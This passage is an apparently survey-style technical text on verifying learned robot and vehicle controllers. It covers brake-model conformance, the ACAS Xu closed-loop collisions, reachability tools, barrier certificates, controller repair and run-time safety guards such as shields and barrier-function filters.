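Lützow and colleagues tried reachset conformance on real brake hardware. They recorded 1.5 s of each of eight stops from the equivalent of 100 km/h, all with the same commanded pressure. The temperature varied, and some stops involved water or a corroded disc. A deterministic model fitted jointly to six of the stops had a mean squared pressure error at least seven times as large as that of models fitted to one stop each. The researchers then added ranges for six unknown terms, just wide enough to cover the six stops. The resulting sets also contained the two held-out stops.

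This is encouraging, but both held-back stops were dry, and the six used for fitting included the wet and corroded ones. Holding those back instead would have made the test harder.

The paper also gives a bound on how often new runs will stay inside the sets. With p fitted parameters and n recorded runs, the expected probability is at least

1 − p/(n + 1)

For six parameters and six runs, this comes to 1 − 6/7, or 14%. The researchers say a useful guarantee would need many more tests. By their formula, a 95% guarantee with six parameters takes 119 runs and a 99% guarantee takes 599. The new run must also come from the same source as the recorded ones, so that the order of the runs carries no information. All eight stops used one pressure command, so the bound does not cover a driver who presses the pedal differently.

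The researchers then doubled a gain in the pressure controller and recorded another stop. Pressure now built up faster, and the measurements left the old sets between 0.2 and 0.4 s, so a change that a developer might make in an afternoon had cost the model its conformance. A quick update widened the range for the pressure dynamics from 1.30 to 1.71 and the range for the torque measurement from 0.27 to 0.73, after which the sets contained the new stop. The update ensures this by construction, though, and a single run after the change is too little data to give a useful probability that the sets will contain the next one. When there are no new data, Lützow and colleagues suggest widening the ranges by engineering judgement and repeating the safety check, without claiming a statistical guarantee.

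#### Why a bound can fail a test but never pass for good

A disturbance bound must hold for every run under the operating conditions, so one run outside it refutes it. Extending the bound from recorded runs to all others always requires a further assumption, such as that future runs resemble past ones or that braking changes only gradually with speed. For example, if the warehouse robot makes a hundred stops on a dry floor and never brakes at less than 2.1 m/s², those stops do not show whether it can brake at 2 m/s² or only 1 m/s² on a wet floor, and more dry stops would not help.

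An error bound fitted to a robot arm's recorded motions can fail when the arm picks up something new. *Robust Convex Model Predictive Control with collision avoidance guarantees for robot manipulators* (2025) fits an error formula to data from a Franka arm, then raises its constant term until the formula over-estimates the recorded errors. In *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026), researchers attached a partly filled water bottle to a moving arm after 15 seconds, and the measured disturbance began to vary much more. Over the whole run, the typical tracking error was about 14 mm for a conventional controller and 9 mm for one with a learned correction. The paper's own controller, which estimates the disturbance as the arm moves and bounds it with a statistical method called conformal prediction, kept the error to about 4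 mm. These figures are averages, so they show better tracking but not whether the largest error stayed within a bound.

### Learned models and the assumptions behind their error bounds

Instead of fitting a few ranges, engineers can learn how the model's error depends on speed, load or position. A Gaussian process, the method that Jiang and colleagues build into their planning model, returns an estimate m(x) for each state x and a standard deviation σ(x), which grows with distance from the data. A typical bound has the form

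|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ βσ(x)

where f is the true error and β depends on the required probability. It holds if f is as smooth as the method assumes and the measurement noise is of the assumed type. The failure can be hard to see. Once someone has fixed the method's settings, σ depends on where the measurements lie but not on their values. Suppose the robot learned its braking at 2 m/s on a dry floor, and wetness is not one of the inputs. On the wet floor σ(x) is just as small as before, and the model is confidently wrong.

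A Lipschitz bound makes the smoothness assumption explicit by limiting how fast the error can change. Suppose the robot's braking model is off by at most 0.1 m/s² at test speeds 0.5 m/s apart, and the error changes by at most 0.4 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed. Every speed between two tests is within 0.25 m/s of one of them, so the error there is at most 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.2 m/s². The assumption fails at the edge of a puddle, where braking changes abruptly.

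Chou's *Safely Integrating Perception, Planning, and Control for Robust Learning-Based Robot Autonomy* uses such a limit to define a "trusted domain" around the training data, and the planner keeps the robot inside it. In simulations with a car and a rope, this method was safe, while methods that left the domain were often unsafe. But Chou also estimates the limit from data, and the estimate can be too low if the data contain no abrupt change.

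#### How much data the guarantees need

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys a few hundred papers, mostly on methods that construct a proof from data without first fitting a model. It groups the guarantees by the assumption each one relies on to hold beyond the data.

| Basis of the guarantee | Data needed | Assumption | Sign that it has failed |
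|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | About 5,000 for a 1% risk (ten design variables) | New cases come from the same distribution | Violations are more frequent than promised |
| Limited rate of change | 10ⁿ for n dimensions, with ten points in each | The limit is correct | A measurement between grid points exceeds the bound |
| Known structure, such as linearity | One run, at least as many steps as states and inputs together | The structure is correct | Predictions miss by more than the noise allows |

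The first row comes from the formula

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + v + 1)

where ε is the accepted risk of a violation, δ the chance that the samples mislead and v the number of design variables. With v = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = one in a million, N is just under 5,000. Reducing δ to one in ten billion raises N only to about 6,800, whereas reducing ε to 0.001 multiplies it by ten. Confidence is cheap in this formula, and a low risk is expensive.

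The second method leaves no such risk if the machine is deterministic, but a robot arm with fourteen dimensions would need 10¹⁴ measurements, and more if the grid also covers its commands. The third method needs very little data. A linear model of the aisle robot has two states and one input, so three time steps could be enough if the measurements are free of noise and the robot's movements were sufficiently varied. If the measurements are noisy, the method also needs a bound on the noise or its distribution.

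Samari and colleagues consider the first two methods suitable mainly for simulators, because both require restarting the system repeatedly. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) trains a network to bound the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, with a guarantee that extends to states outside the training data. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) does the same for simulators with random behaviour. A controller designed with these bounds is safe in the simulator, but the difference between the simulator and the machine still has to be measured.

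### Checking the assumption while the robot runs

No test before deployment can settle whether the model covers everything the machine will do, so the robot should keep testing the model during operation. At each time step, software can compute the set of states that the model allows next and check whether the measured state lies in it, with an allowance for sensor error. If it doesn't, the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer applies. This check detects harmless departures from the model as well as dangerous ones. It would have flagged the faster pressure build-up on the test bench, even though faster build-up helps the car stop.

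This check can detect weak brakes too late to prevent an overrun. Suppose the robot on the wet floor starts its emergency stop 1 m before the line. After 0.1 s it should have slowed to 1.8 m/s, but it is still moving at 1.9 m/s, so the software can detect that the brakes are weak. The robot has 0.80 m left and needs 1.80 m to stop, so it will overrun by 1 m, just as it would have without the check. It is already braking as hard as the floor allows, so no command can shorten the stop. Real brakes also take time to respond. With the test bench's delay of 0.14 s, the warehouse robot would travel 0.28 m before there was any braking to measure. Kim and colleagues warn of the same problem in robot arms, where a policy moved from simulation to hardware may still complete its tasks while its safety interventions trigger too late.

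The robot therefore has to test its brakes while it still has room to stop if they are weak. It has to brake hard, because a gentle stop at 0.5 m/s² shows only that it can brake at that rate. The test also has to last long enough to measure the deceleration accurately. If each speed reading can be off by 0.02 m/s, a 0.1 s test measures the deceleration to within 0.4 m/s², and a 0.5 s test to within 0.08 m/s². From 2 m/s on a good floor, the longer test takes 0.75 m and halves the robot's speed.

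Until the robot has passed such a test, it should assume b = 1. It can still drive at 2 m/s far from the line, but at most 1.4 m/s when the line is 1 m away. After passing, it can use the higher value, but only on a floor like the one where it braked. A test at the dry end of the aisle does not reveal a puddle in front of the crossing. The builder can add a sensor that detects water, repeat the test closer to the line, or keep b = 1 for any stretch of floor that the robot has not tested recently. To decide how recent a test must be, the builder also needs a bound on how quickly the floor can become wet.

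## Verifying a learned controller together with the system it drives

Even with a reliable bound on the brakes, the robot can cross the line if the controller brakes too late. The braking proof covers any controller that accelerates only when condition C allows it. If a neural network chooses the acceleration, someone has to show that the network meets this requirement or that the robot stays behind the line for some other reason.

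An open-loop check examines the network alone and determines whether its output is acceptable for every input in some range. A closed-loop check follows the network and the machine together over time. A network can pass a sensible open-loop check and still cause an accident. Suppose a robot at 2 m/s needs exactly 1 m to stop, and an engineer therefore proves that the network brakes fully whenever the line is less than 1 m away. The robot can still cross the line even though this property holds. If the network holds its speed with 1.05 m left, the robot has only 0.85 m left at the next command, and full braking takes it 0.15 m over the line.

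### Collision avoidance between aircraft

The best-known example of this gap is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it advises the aircraft to turn left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or reports that there is no conflict. Its designers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a table. The table was so large that they trained 45 neural networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space. The system chooses a network based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft and the other aircraft (the intruder) are at the same altitude. The network's five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds.

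#### What the open-loop proofs showed

The networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Once a checker fixes whether each unit's input is positive or negative, the whole network is a linear function and easy to analyse. But each network has 300 units, which allows 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so any method is likely to be slow in the worst case.

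The algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear constraints. It searches for an input that violates the property, and if it shows that none exists, the property holds. During the search, a unit's input and output can be temporarily inconsistent. The algorithm corrects these inconsistencies one at a time and splits a unit into its two cases only when the corrections aren't enough, so many units never need to be split. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units.

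Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks always output "no conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs leave the advice unchanged. None of these properties describes where the aircraft goes after it follows the advice, or what advice it gets a second later.

#### Collisions in the closed loop

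*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) checks whether the aircraft avoid each other. It assumes favourable conditions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

Their method works backwards from collisions. They count two aircraft as colliding if they are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. They divide these states into about 1.27 million pieces and compute, for each piece, where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. To find out which of these earlier states lead to the collision, they add a step that rounds positions, speeds and headings before they enter the network. The program can then run the network once on each rounded state and discard the states in which the network would have given different advice. It repeats this second by second.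 If no earlier states remain, the rounded system is safe. If the program reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete run from a permitted start to a collision.

The program usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the aircraft still collided when the researchers replayed such runs on the original networks, without rounding. In one run, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advice changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing passed from −180° to 180°. Both numbers describe the same direction, but the network's input jumped suddenly, and Bak and Tran suspect that this caused the collision.

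Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. The researchers simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters in which the altitude difference was shrinking, and found a collision in roughly one batch in 14. The aircraft in those collisions never flew faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

With the aircraft's speed restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the program proved the rounded system safe. This took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof applies only if the aircraft flies with the rounding step. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in less than half a second, so the proof does not rule out collisions that occur between checks. Bak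 and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to the time in between.

The collisions show that five years of correct proofs about these networks had not settled whether the system using them was safe. The networks were an early prototype, so later versions of the system may still be safe.

### Following the loop forwards

Most closed-loop tools work forwards from a set of starting states. At each control step the tool:

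1. computes a set that contains every command the network could give from the current set of states;
2. uses the equations of motion to compute every state the machine could pass through before the next command;
3. checks that none of these states is unsafe;
4. takes the states at the end of the period as the new current set.

If the new set lies inside the old one and the tool has found no unsafe state, the machine is safe forever, because the same argument applies to every later step. Otherwise, the guarantee covers only the steps the tool has computed.

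The sets are over-approximations, and they can grow even when the machine itself is settling down. Take a system with a single state x, a network with two ReLUs, and a simple rule of motion:

u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

x⁺ = x + 0.5u

If x is positive, the network outputs −x + 0, and if x is negative, it outputs 0 + (−x). Either way u = −x, so x⁺ = 0.5x and the state halves at every step. A state that starts anywhere in [−1, 1] is within about 0.03 of zero after five steps.

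Plain interval arithmetic gives a very different result. If x lies in [−r, r], then ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, r], so u lies in [−r, r] and x⁺ in [−1.5r, 1.5r]. The interval grows by half at every step, and after five steps its radius is 7.6. The calculation is correct, but it allows for combinations that cannot occur, such as x = 1 together with u = 1, because interval arithmetic keeps only the range of each quantity and not how u depends on x.

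The remedy is to write the bounds as functions of x. For x in [−r, r], ReLU(x) lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5r, and ReLU(−x) lies between −0.5x and −0.5x + 0.5r. Together, these bounds put u within 0.5r of −x, so x⁺ is within 0.25r of 0.5x. The new radius is therefore at most 0.75r, and the set shrinks. With r = 1, the next state lies in [−0.75, 0.75], which is inside [−1, 1], so checking a single step proves that the state never leaves [−1, 1].

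The remaining error arises because x can be positive or negative in the starting set. If the tool splits the set at zero and analyzes the halves separately, each ReLU is linear on each half, and the result is exact.

| Method | Radius after one step | Radius after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| Linear bounds that keep x | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Linear bounds, with a split at zero | 0.5 | 0.03 |
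| True system | 0.5 | 0.03 |

Current tools use richer versions of the same idea. According to the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on neural network controllers (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), CORA represents sets by polynomials with shared variables, which keep track of which quantities depend on each other after they pass through the network. CROWN-Reach inserts linear bounds on the network into a polynomial description of the motion. Both tools also split sets when necessary, which takes a lot of computation in many dimensions. For a drone with twelve state variables, CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces.

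### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can prove safety without a reachable set. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state and satisfies three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every permitted starting state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. B(x⁺) ≤ B(x) for every state x, where x⁺ is any state that can follow x under the controller and the allowed disturbances.

B is at most zero at the start and never rises, so the system can't reach a state where B is positive at any future step. For the system with two ReLUs, if every state with |x| ≥ 2 is unsafe, then B(x) = x² − 1 is a barrier certificate. It is at most zero on the starting interval [−1, 1] and at least 3 on the unsafe states, and each step changes it from x² − 1 to x²/4 − 1, which is never larger.

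The third condition is stricter than necessary. The natural candidate for B in the warehouse robot example is v² − 2b(m − p), which is positive whenever the robot is past the line. It rises every time the robot accelerates, even 50 m from the line, where accelerating is harmless. It is enough to require that if B is at most zero now, it is also at most zero at the next step. Samari and colleagues describe another relaxation, in which B may rise by a limited amount for a few steps as long as it has no net rise over any k consecutive steps.

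#### Training the controller and the certificate together

For a system that a neural network controls, there is rarely an obvious formula for B. Researchers therefore often represent B by a second network and train it together with the controller. The training program samples states, simulates one step from each, and adds up the violations of the three conditions:

loss = Σ max(0, B(x)) + Σ max(0, −B(x)) + Σ max(0, B(x⁺) − B(x))

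The first sum runs over sampled starting states, the second over unsafe states and the third over all samples. In practice, the program also requires a small margin. Since x⁺ depends on the controller's command, training can reduce the third sum either by adjusting B to suit the controller's behaviour or by adjusting the controller so that B can certify it.

A loss of zero shows only that the conditions hold at the sampled states, so it doesn't prove that the certificate is valid. If training leaves a fault in a strip 0.0001 wide somewhere in [−1, 1], there is about a 61% chance that 10,000 random samples all miss it. A separate solver therefore has to search the whole range for a state that violates one of the conditions. If it proves that there is none, the certificate is valid, however the network was trained. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the samples and trains again.

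This loop may never finish, since training that removes one violation can introduce another. Failing to find a valid certificate does not show that the system is unsafe, as Samari and colleagues point out. The solver's task is also harder than an open-loop check because the third condition involves the controller, the equations of motion and two copies of B, and every ReLU in them adds a possible split. Bak and Tran also mention that rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic can invalidate a network verifier's guarantee.

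### Checking a network against a proved envelope

Forward reachability and barrier certificates both require a program to analyze the network and the motion together. In 2024, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer developed a method that separates the two. A theorem prover first establishes which commands are safe in each state, without reference to the network. This set of safe commands is called the control envelope. A network verifier then checks, in open loop, that the network's command is always in the envelope.

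For the warehouse robot, the envelope is condition C from the braking proof, with the network's proposed acceleration in place of the maximum acceleration A. The condition is slightly different if the robot would stop before the next command. With b = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, a robot travelling at 2 m/s with 1.25 m left before the line may accelerate at up to about 0.47 m/s². The verifier searches the operating conditions for a distance and speed at which the network's output violates the condition. If there are none, the theorem prover's result applies to the network, and the robot stays behind the line for as long as it runs.

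An open-loop check is enough here because the property comes from a proof about the motion. The rule "brake within 1 m of the line" failed because an engineer had guessed it.

Mitsch argues in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that this matters most for long runs. Reachability tools could in theory follow a system for any length of time, but the sets they compute grow so much that the guarantees cover seconds at most, which is of little use for a flight of several hours. The inequalities in an envelope are usually nonlinear, as condition C is, while most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. The method of Teuber and colleagues therefore includes a step that extends such verifiers to nonlinear constraints. The tool ModelPlex derives the inequalities from the proved model, so nobody has to copy them by hand.

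The method requires an envelope that someone can prove safe, and it rejects any network that leaves the envelope, even one that is safe. If the verifier finds states where the network leaves the envelope, engineers can retrain the network or have a run-time guard take over in those states.

The guarantee for a network that passes also depends on the assumptions behind the envelope. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the same condition for a car approaching a stop sign. They point out that a real car is not given the sign's position and has to work it out from its cameras. The designer must also know what every other vehicle or person might do.

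Steering the network towards the envelope during training would help. Mitsch proposes adding the margin by which a command satisfies the envelope to the training reward. The little evidence available is discouraging. When Fulton and colleagues penalised a network for proposing actions that a safety check rejected, its performance fell and it did not learn to stay away from danger. But this was an exploratory test in the Atari game *Road Runner*, and a penalty for each rejected action gives the network less information than a graded margin would.

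### What the tools can verify in 2026

Sasaki and colleagues report how four tools performed on twelve closed-loop problems, all run on the same hardware. The table gives how long three of the tools took to verify six of the problems.

| Task | State variables | Hidden neurons | Period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 100 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
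| Drive a simple car to a goal | 4 | 500 | 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Avoid an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Avoid an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Bring a drone to a set altitude | 12 | 192 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | not verified |
| Dock a spacecraft within a speed limit | 4 | 512 | 40 s | not verified | no result | not verified |

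The number of neurons does not predict the difficulty of verification very well. The network with 500 neurons was easy for all three tools, while a network with 128 was hard or impossible, depending on how its designers had trained it. For the robust version, they trained it on sets of states instead of single points, which makes the network react less sharply to small changes. This cut CORA's time from almost seven minutes to about two seconds, a larger gain than any tool made in the past year. Someone who needs a proof can therefore benefit from planning for it before training begins.

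The spacecraft problem shows how growing reachable sets can prevent a proof. The spacecraft behaves well in simulation, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". JuliaReach could prove the speed limit only after the researchers halved the range of initial velocities. The organisers attribute the difficulty to the speed limit itself, which is a nonlinear function of position and velocity. Frequent commands also make verification harder. One network balances a pole on a moving cart with a new command every 0.02 s, or 500 commands in 10 s. CORA verified it only after the starting ranges were cut to 40% of their original width in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original set.

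Violations are usually much easier to find than proofs of safety. The competition includes a system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. If the aircraft starts with a descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, CORA proves that it avoids the other aircraft for ten seconds. At 25.5 feet per second, CORA takes less than a tenth of a second to find a collision. At 22.5, the aircraft is safe if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but not if the pilot always chooses the worst. An open-loop check of the networks could not have shown this difference.

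The fourth tool, immrax, verified the first task in 0.12 s, but it models the network as reacting continuously instead of once every 0.1 s. On a pendulum problem that the other three tools verified, immrax found a violation. Both results can be correct, because a controller that reacts continuously makes a different system.

No network in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, though JuliaReach solved several of them two to four times faster.

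### Repairing a controller that fails

When verification fails, blocking the commands that lead directly to an unsafe state often comes too late, since a car that is already going too fast may have no safe command left. Retraining can correct the earlier mistake, but it changes the whole network and may create new faults.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use the failed analysis to find the step at which the controller should have acted differently. Their method, ReachECO, works on learned controllers that round their inputs. Rounding divides the state space into finitely many cells with one command each, so ReachECO can change the command in one cell without affecting the others.

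The program follows the reachable set forward until it meets an unsafe state. It then looks for a different command in the last cell before the failure. If no command there helps, it goes back one step at a time, looking for a command that lets the machine stay safe for two steps, then three, and so on. It records states from which no available command can prevent an accident, so that it does not examine them again. Different failures can require different commands in the same cell, so a solver searches for one assignment of commands that satisfies all the requirements. The program then updates the controller and resumes the forward analysis from the earliest step that the change could affect.

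Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always stops and that any controller it returns as repaired is safe in the model, either for the period examined or forever. The procedure can stop without an answer, but it finds a repair if it tries every available command, the solver does not run out of time, and the reachability analysis is precise enough to certify one.

ReachECO was tested on a car that must not hit the car in front. Given the exact set of states in which a crash is unavoidable, it repaired and verified five controllers in about 2 s each and changed the command in 8% of the cells. Retraining the same controllers until they passed verification took 25 s and changed 97% of the cells. For an ordinary ReLU network, retraining combined with the verifier of Teuber and colleagues took about half an hour on average. When ReachECO was given only the definition of a crash, with full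 braking as the only alternative command, it took 19 s and changed about 13% of the cells. The proof shows that the repaired controllers can run indefinitely without a crash behind a car that keeps a constant speed, but it does not cover a car in front that brakes.

The method also certified three controllers for a version of the spacecraft problem. In the one with the most unsafe behaviour, it changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. The competition's network does not round its inputs, so these results do not solve the competition problem.

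In a third test, a small car behaved safely in 1,000 simulated runs, but its controller failed verification. Changing 39 cells was enough to certify the controller. The car had almost never visited some of these cells in simulation. The repair may have removed a rare danger that the simulations missed, or one that existed only in the over-approximation. Either way, the builder gets a certified controller but can't conclude from the repair that the original was unsafe.

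All three tests involve only a few state variables, and the search takes a lot of computation when the decision that leads to the accident comes many steps before it. Kresse and colleagues call handling larger systems the most important open problem.

### The size of the networks that now drive robots

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These models commonly have billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenVLA, an openly available model from 2024, has about 7 billion. That is roughly 100,000 times as many as the spacecraft network, which has about 68,000 and which the competition's tools could not verify for its full starting set.

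Faster tools alone will not close this gap. Bak and Tran's method works with networks of any size because it only runs them, but it needs the number of inputs to be small. ACAS Xu reads five numbers, while a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 150,000. Rounding each of those to one of two values would still leave 2^150,000 possible images. An envelope check has the same problem because it must also cover every input. For now, a closed-loop proof is realistic for a small network that reads a few measured quantities, such as one that turns a planned path into motor commands, but not for the large model that decides where the robot should go.

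## Guarding a controller that cannot be verified

If a learned controller is too large to verify, a builder can still use it by putting a run-time guard between it and the motors. The guard checks each command before the machine executes it. If the command could lead to a dangerous state, the guard switches to a backup controller that is simple enough to verify. In the warehouse robot, the backup controller only has to brake.

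A state is recoverable if the backup controller, taking over there, keeps the machine safe from then on. At each decision, the guard computes every state the proposed command could leave the machine in at the next decision. It allows the command only if the machine stays safe until then and all of those states are recoverable. Otherwise the backup controller takes over. The current state is recoverable because the guard checked this at the previous decision. A machine that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays safe whatever the learned controller proposes. The learned controller needs no proof, and its developers can retrain it without changing the guard's proof.

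The argument depends on four conditions:

- The estimated state is correct to within a known error.
- The model allows for everything the machine might do, including its weakest braking.
- The guard finishes its check, and the backup controller takes effect, within the time that the check assumed.
- The backup controller works from every state that the guard counts as recoverable, and not only from those in which engineers have tried it.

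The guard's own software also has to be correct, and no command may reach the motors by another route.

### The last moment to brake

Suppose a neural network chooses the warehouse robot's acceleration and the guard checks its choice every 0.1 s. The robot is driving at 2 m/s and the network asks for the full 1 m/s². Before the next decision the robot would travel

2 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.205 m

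and reach 2.1 m/s. From that speed it needs 2.1²/(2 × 2) = 1.1025 m to stop. The position estimate may be off by 0.05 m, so the guard has to brake if the measured distance to the line is less than

0.205 + 1.1025 + 0.05 = 1.3575 m

or about 1.36 m. This is the braking condition from the hybrid proof, now used as a check on a running controller.

A guard that takes the proposed command into account can often intervene later. If the network's command is to hold speed, the robot needs 0.20 + 1.00 + 0.05 = 1.25 m. Between 1.25 and 1.36 m, the guard can therefore block acceleration but let the robot hold its speed.

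A short delay can invalidate the argument. Suppose the guard lets the robot accelerate at exactly 1.3575 m and orders it to brake at the next decision, but the order takes another 0.1 s to reach the brakes while the robot keeps accelerating. With the worst position error, the robot starts to brake at 2.2 m/s with 0.89 m left. It needs 1.21 m, so it stops 0.32 m past the line. A builder who knows about the delay can avoid this by calculating the threshold with 0.2 s instead of 0.1 s, which raises it to 1.68 m.

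### Ways to build the guard

#### Simplex switching

Simplex switches between two complete controllers. The learned controller drives while the state is safely recoverable. When waiting for the next decision might make it too late to recover, Simplex gives full control to the backup controller. It returns control to the learned controller once the machine has a clear safety margin. The design is easy to understand and test, but it makes the robot brake fully in situations where accelerating slightly less would have been enough.

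#### Shields from a finite model

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, survey guards called shields. A program computes a shield by treating safety as a game against an environment that makes the worst possible moves. The shield permits every command from which the machine can still avoid a violation forever. The safe commands for each half-metre cell of the aisle already form such a shield. A post-shield replaces any forbidden command the network chooses, while a pre-shield lets the network choose only from the permitted commands.

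Many older run-time monitors intervene only when the next step would violate a safety rule, which is too late for a robot that needs time to brake.

A shield can also protect a robot while it learns by trial and error. But for large models, the table of permitted commands takes too long to compute or too much memory to store. Könighofer and colleagues have developed a shield that analyses only the next few steps, in the time between two decisions. They can't bound how long the analysis takes, so the method suits tasks in which the machine can safely wait for the result. If the model contains probabilities, a shield can block commands whose risk exceeds a threshold, but its guarantee is then probabilistic.

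#### Control barrier function filters

A control barrier function h is at least zero in safe states and negative in all others. For a machine whose motion follows ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the filter requires

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

where u is the command and α is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which h changes. The inequality lets h fall, but more slowly the closer it is to zero, so it never becomes negative. At each step the filter takes the learned controller's command u_L and solves

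minimise ‖u − u_L‖² subject to the inequality and the limits of the motors

The result is the permitted command closest to the learned controller's output. The inequality is linear in u, so if the motor limits are also linear, finding this command is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in a fraction of a millisecond for a small system.

For the robot, a suitable function is the room it would have left after braking, h = (m − p) − v²/(2b). The inequality then becomes

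a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With α = 1 per second, a robot moving at 2 m/s may no longer accelerate when it is 3 m from the line. At 2 m it must slow down by at least 1 m/s², and at 1 m it must brake fully. Full braking satisfies the inequality as long as h is at least zero, so the filter always has a solution in that range.

A larger α makes the filter act later. With α = 10, it permits full acceleration 1.30 m from the line. But the inequality covers only a single instant, and the command lasts 0.1 s. By the next decision, the robot has 1.095 m left and needs 1.1025 m to stop, so it will stop 7.5 mm over the line even with perfect sensors. The filter therefore needs an extra margin for the time between commands.

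Finding h is the harder problem. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no general method for constructing h for nonlinear systems. One approach in Könighofer and colleagues' survey uses only linear functions, which are easy to compute but make the robot overly cautious.

#### A fail-safe trajectory in reserve

Another kind of guard always stores an escape manoeuvre that it has already verified. Before the robot starts a new stretch of its path, the guard computes a way to stop at the end of that stretch and checks the stretch and the stop together against the constraint. If the check succeeds, the new manoeuvre replaces the stored one. If the check fails or takes too long, the robot executes the stored manoeuvre. A slow computer then delays the robot but doesn't endanger anyone, as long as the check allowed for everything that people and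 vehicles nearby could do in the meantime.

Lunardi and colleagues describe a related method, model predictive shielding. At each step, it simulates the backup controller from the next state and accepts the learned controller's command only if the simulation ends in a state known to be safe. This avoids computing all recoverable states in advance. But a simulation follows only one possible run, so guaranteeing safety under disturbances requires computing reachable sets instead. A long simulation can also be too slow.

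#### Monitors derived from a proof

ModelPlex turns a proved hybrid model into checks that a program can run. One tests whether the proof covers a command, and another tests whether the machine has moved as the model's equations allow. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses both, letting a learning agent try any command that passes the first check. It proves that the agent stays safe as long as reality matches the model. When the second check fails, the agent stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn its way back to states that the model describes. This makes an accident less likely, but the proof no longer applies. The method was tested on a simple model of adaptive cruise control.

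| Design | Needed in advance | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex switch | A verified controller and the states from which it works | Machines that already have a trusted controller and will rarely need it |
| Shield | A finite model small enough to search | Few variables and few commands, or rules about the order of events |
| Barrier function filter | A valid h and enough motor power to satisfy the inequality | Fast machines that need small, smooth corrections |
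| Fail-safe trajectory | A fast check and a state in which the machine can wait | Traffic and other surroundings that change |
| Monitor from a proof | A proved model of the motion | Cases in which an assessor must trace each run-time check to a theorem |

### A constraint mined from driving and walking data

Most guards enforce a constraint that somebody has written by hand. Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPlan*, learn theirs from recordings. The recordings show only acceptable behaviour, so a program creates bad examples by distorting good ones, for instance by making a car follow too closely or run a red light. Each distortion determines which direction is worse but not where the limit lies. A search over formulas in signal temporal logic then maximises

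mean of ρ on recordings − λ₁ × mean of max(0, ρ) on distorted copies − λ₂ × complexity

where ρ is the robustness of the formula on a run, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Logs of car journeys yielded rules about red lights, speed, distance to other vehicles and time to collision. Recordings of people steering robots along pavements yielded 17 limits that must always hold. One of them keeps the robot at least 0.48 m from everything around it, and another raises this to 0.6 m when fewer than three people are nearby.

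A shield based on the driving rules was tested with a vision-language model on Bench2Drive, a set of simulated driving tests. About once a second, the model chooses to accelerate, coast, brake or make an emergency stop. The shield predicts the next five steps for each option. If the model's choice would break a rule while a vehicle or pedestrian is close, the shield substitutes the option with the highest robustness. With the shield, collisions fell from 14 to 4 and red-light violations from 13 to 3, but the car completed 30 routes instead of 32.

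In 1,839 simulated episodes among people, the pavement limits also reduced the share of episodes that ended in a collision from 38.1% to 18.5% for one navigation policy and from 30.1% to 5.2% for a second.

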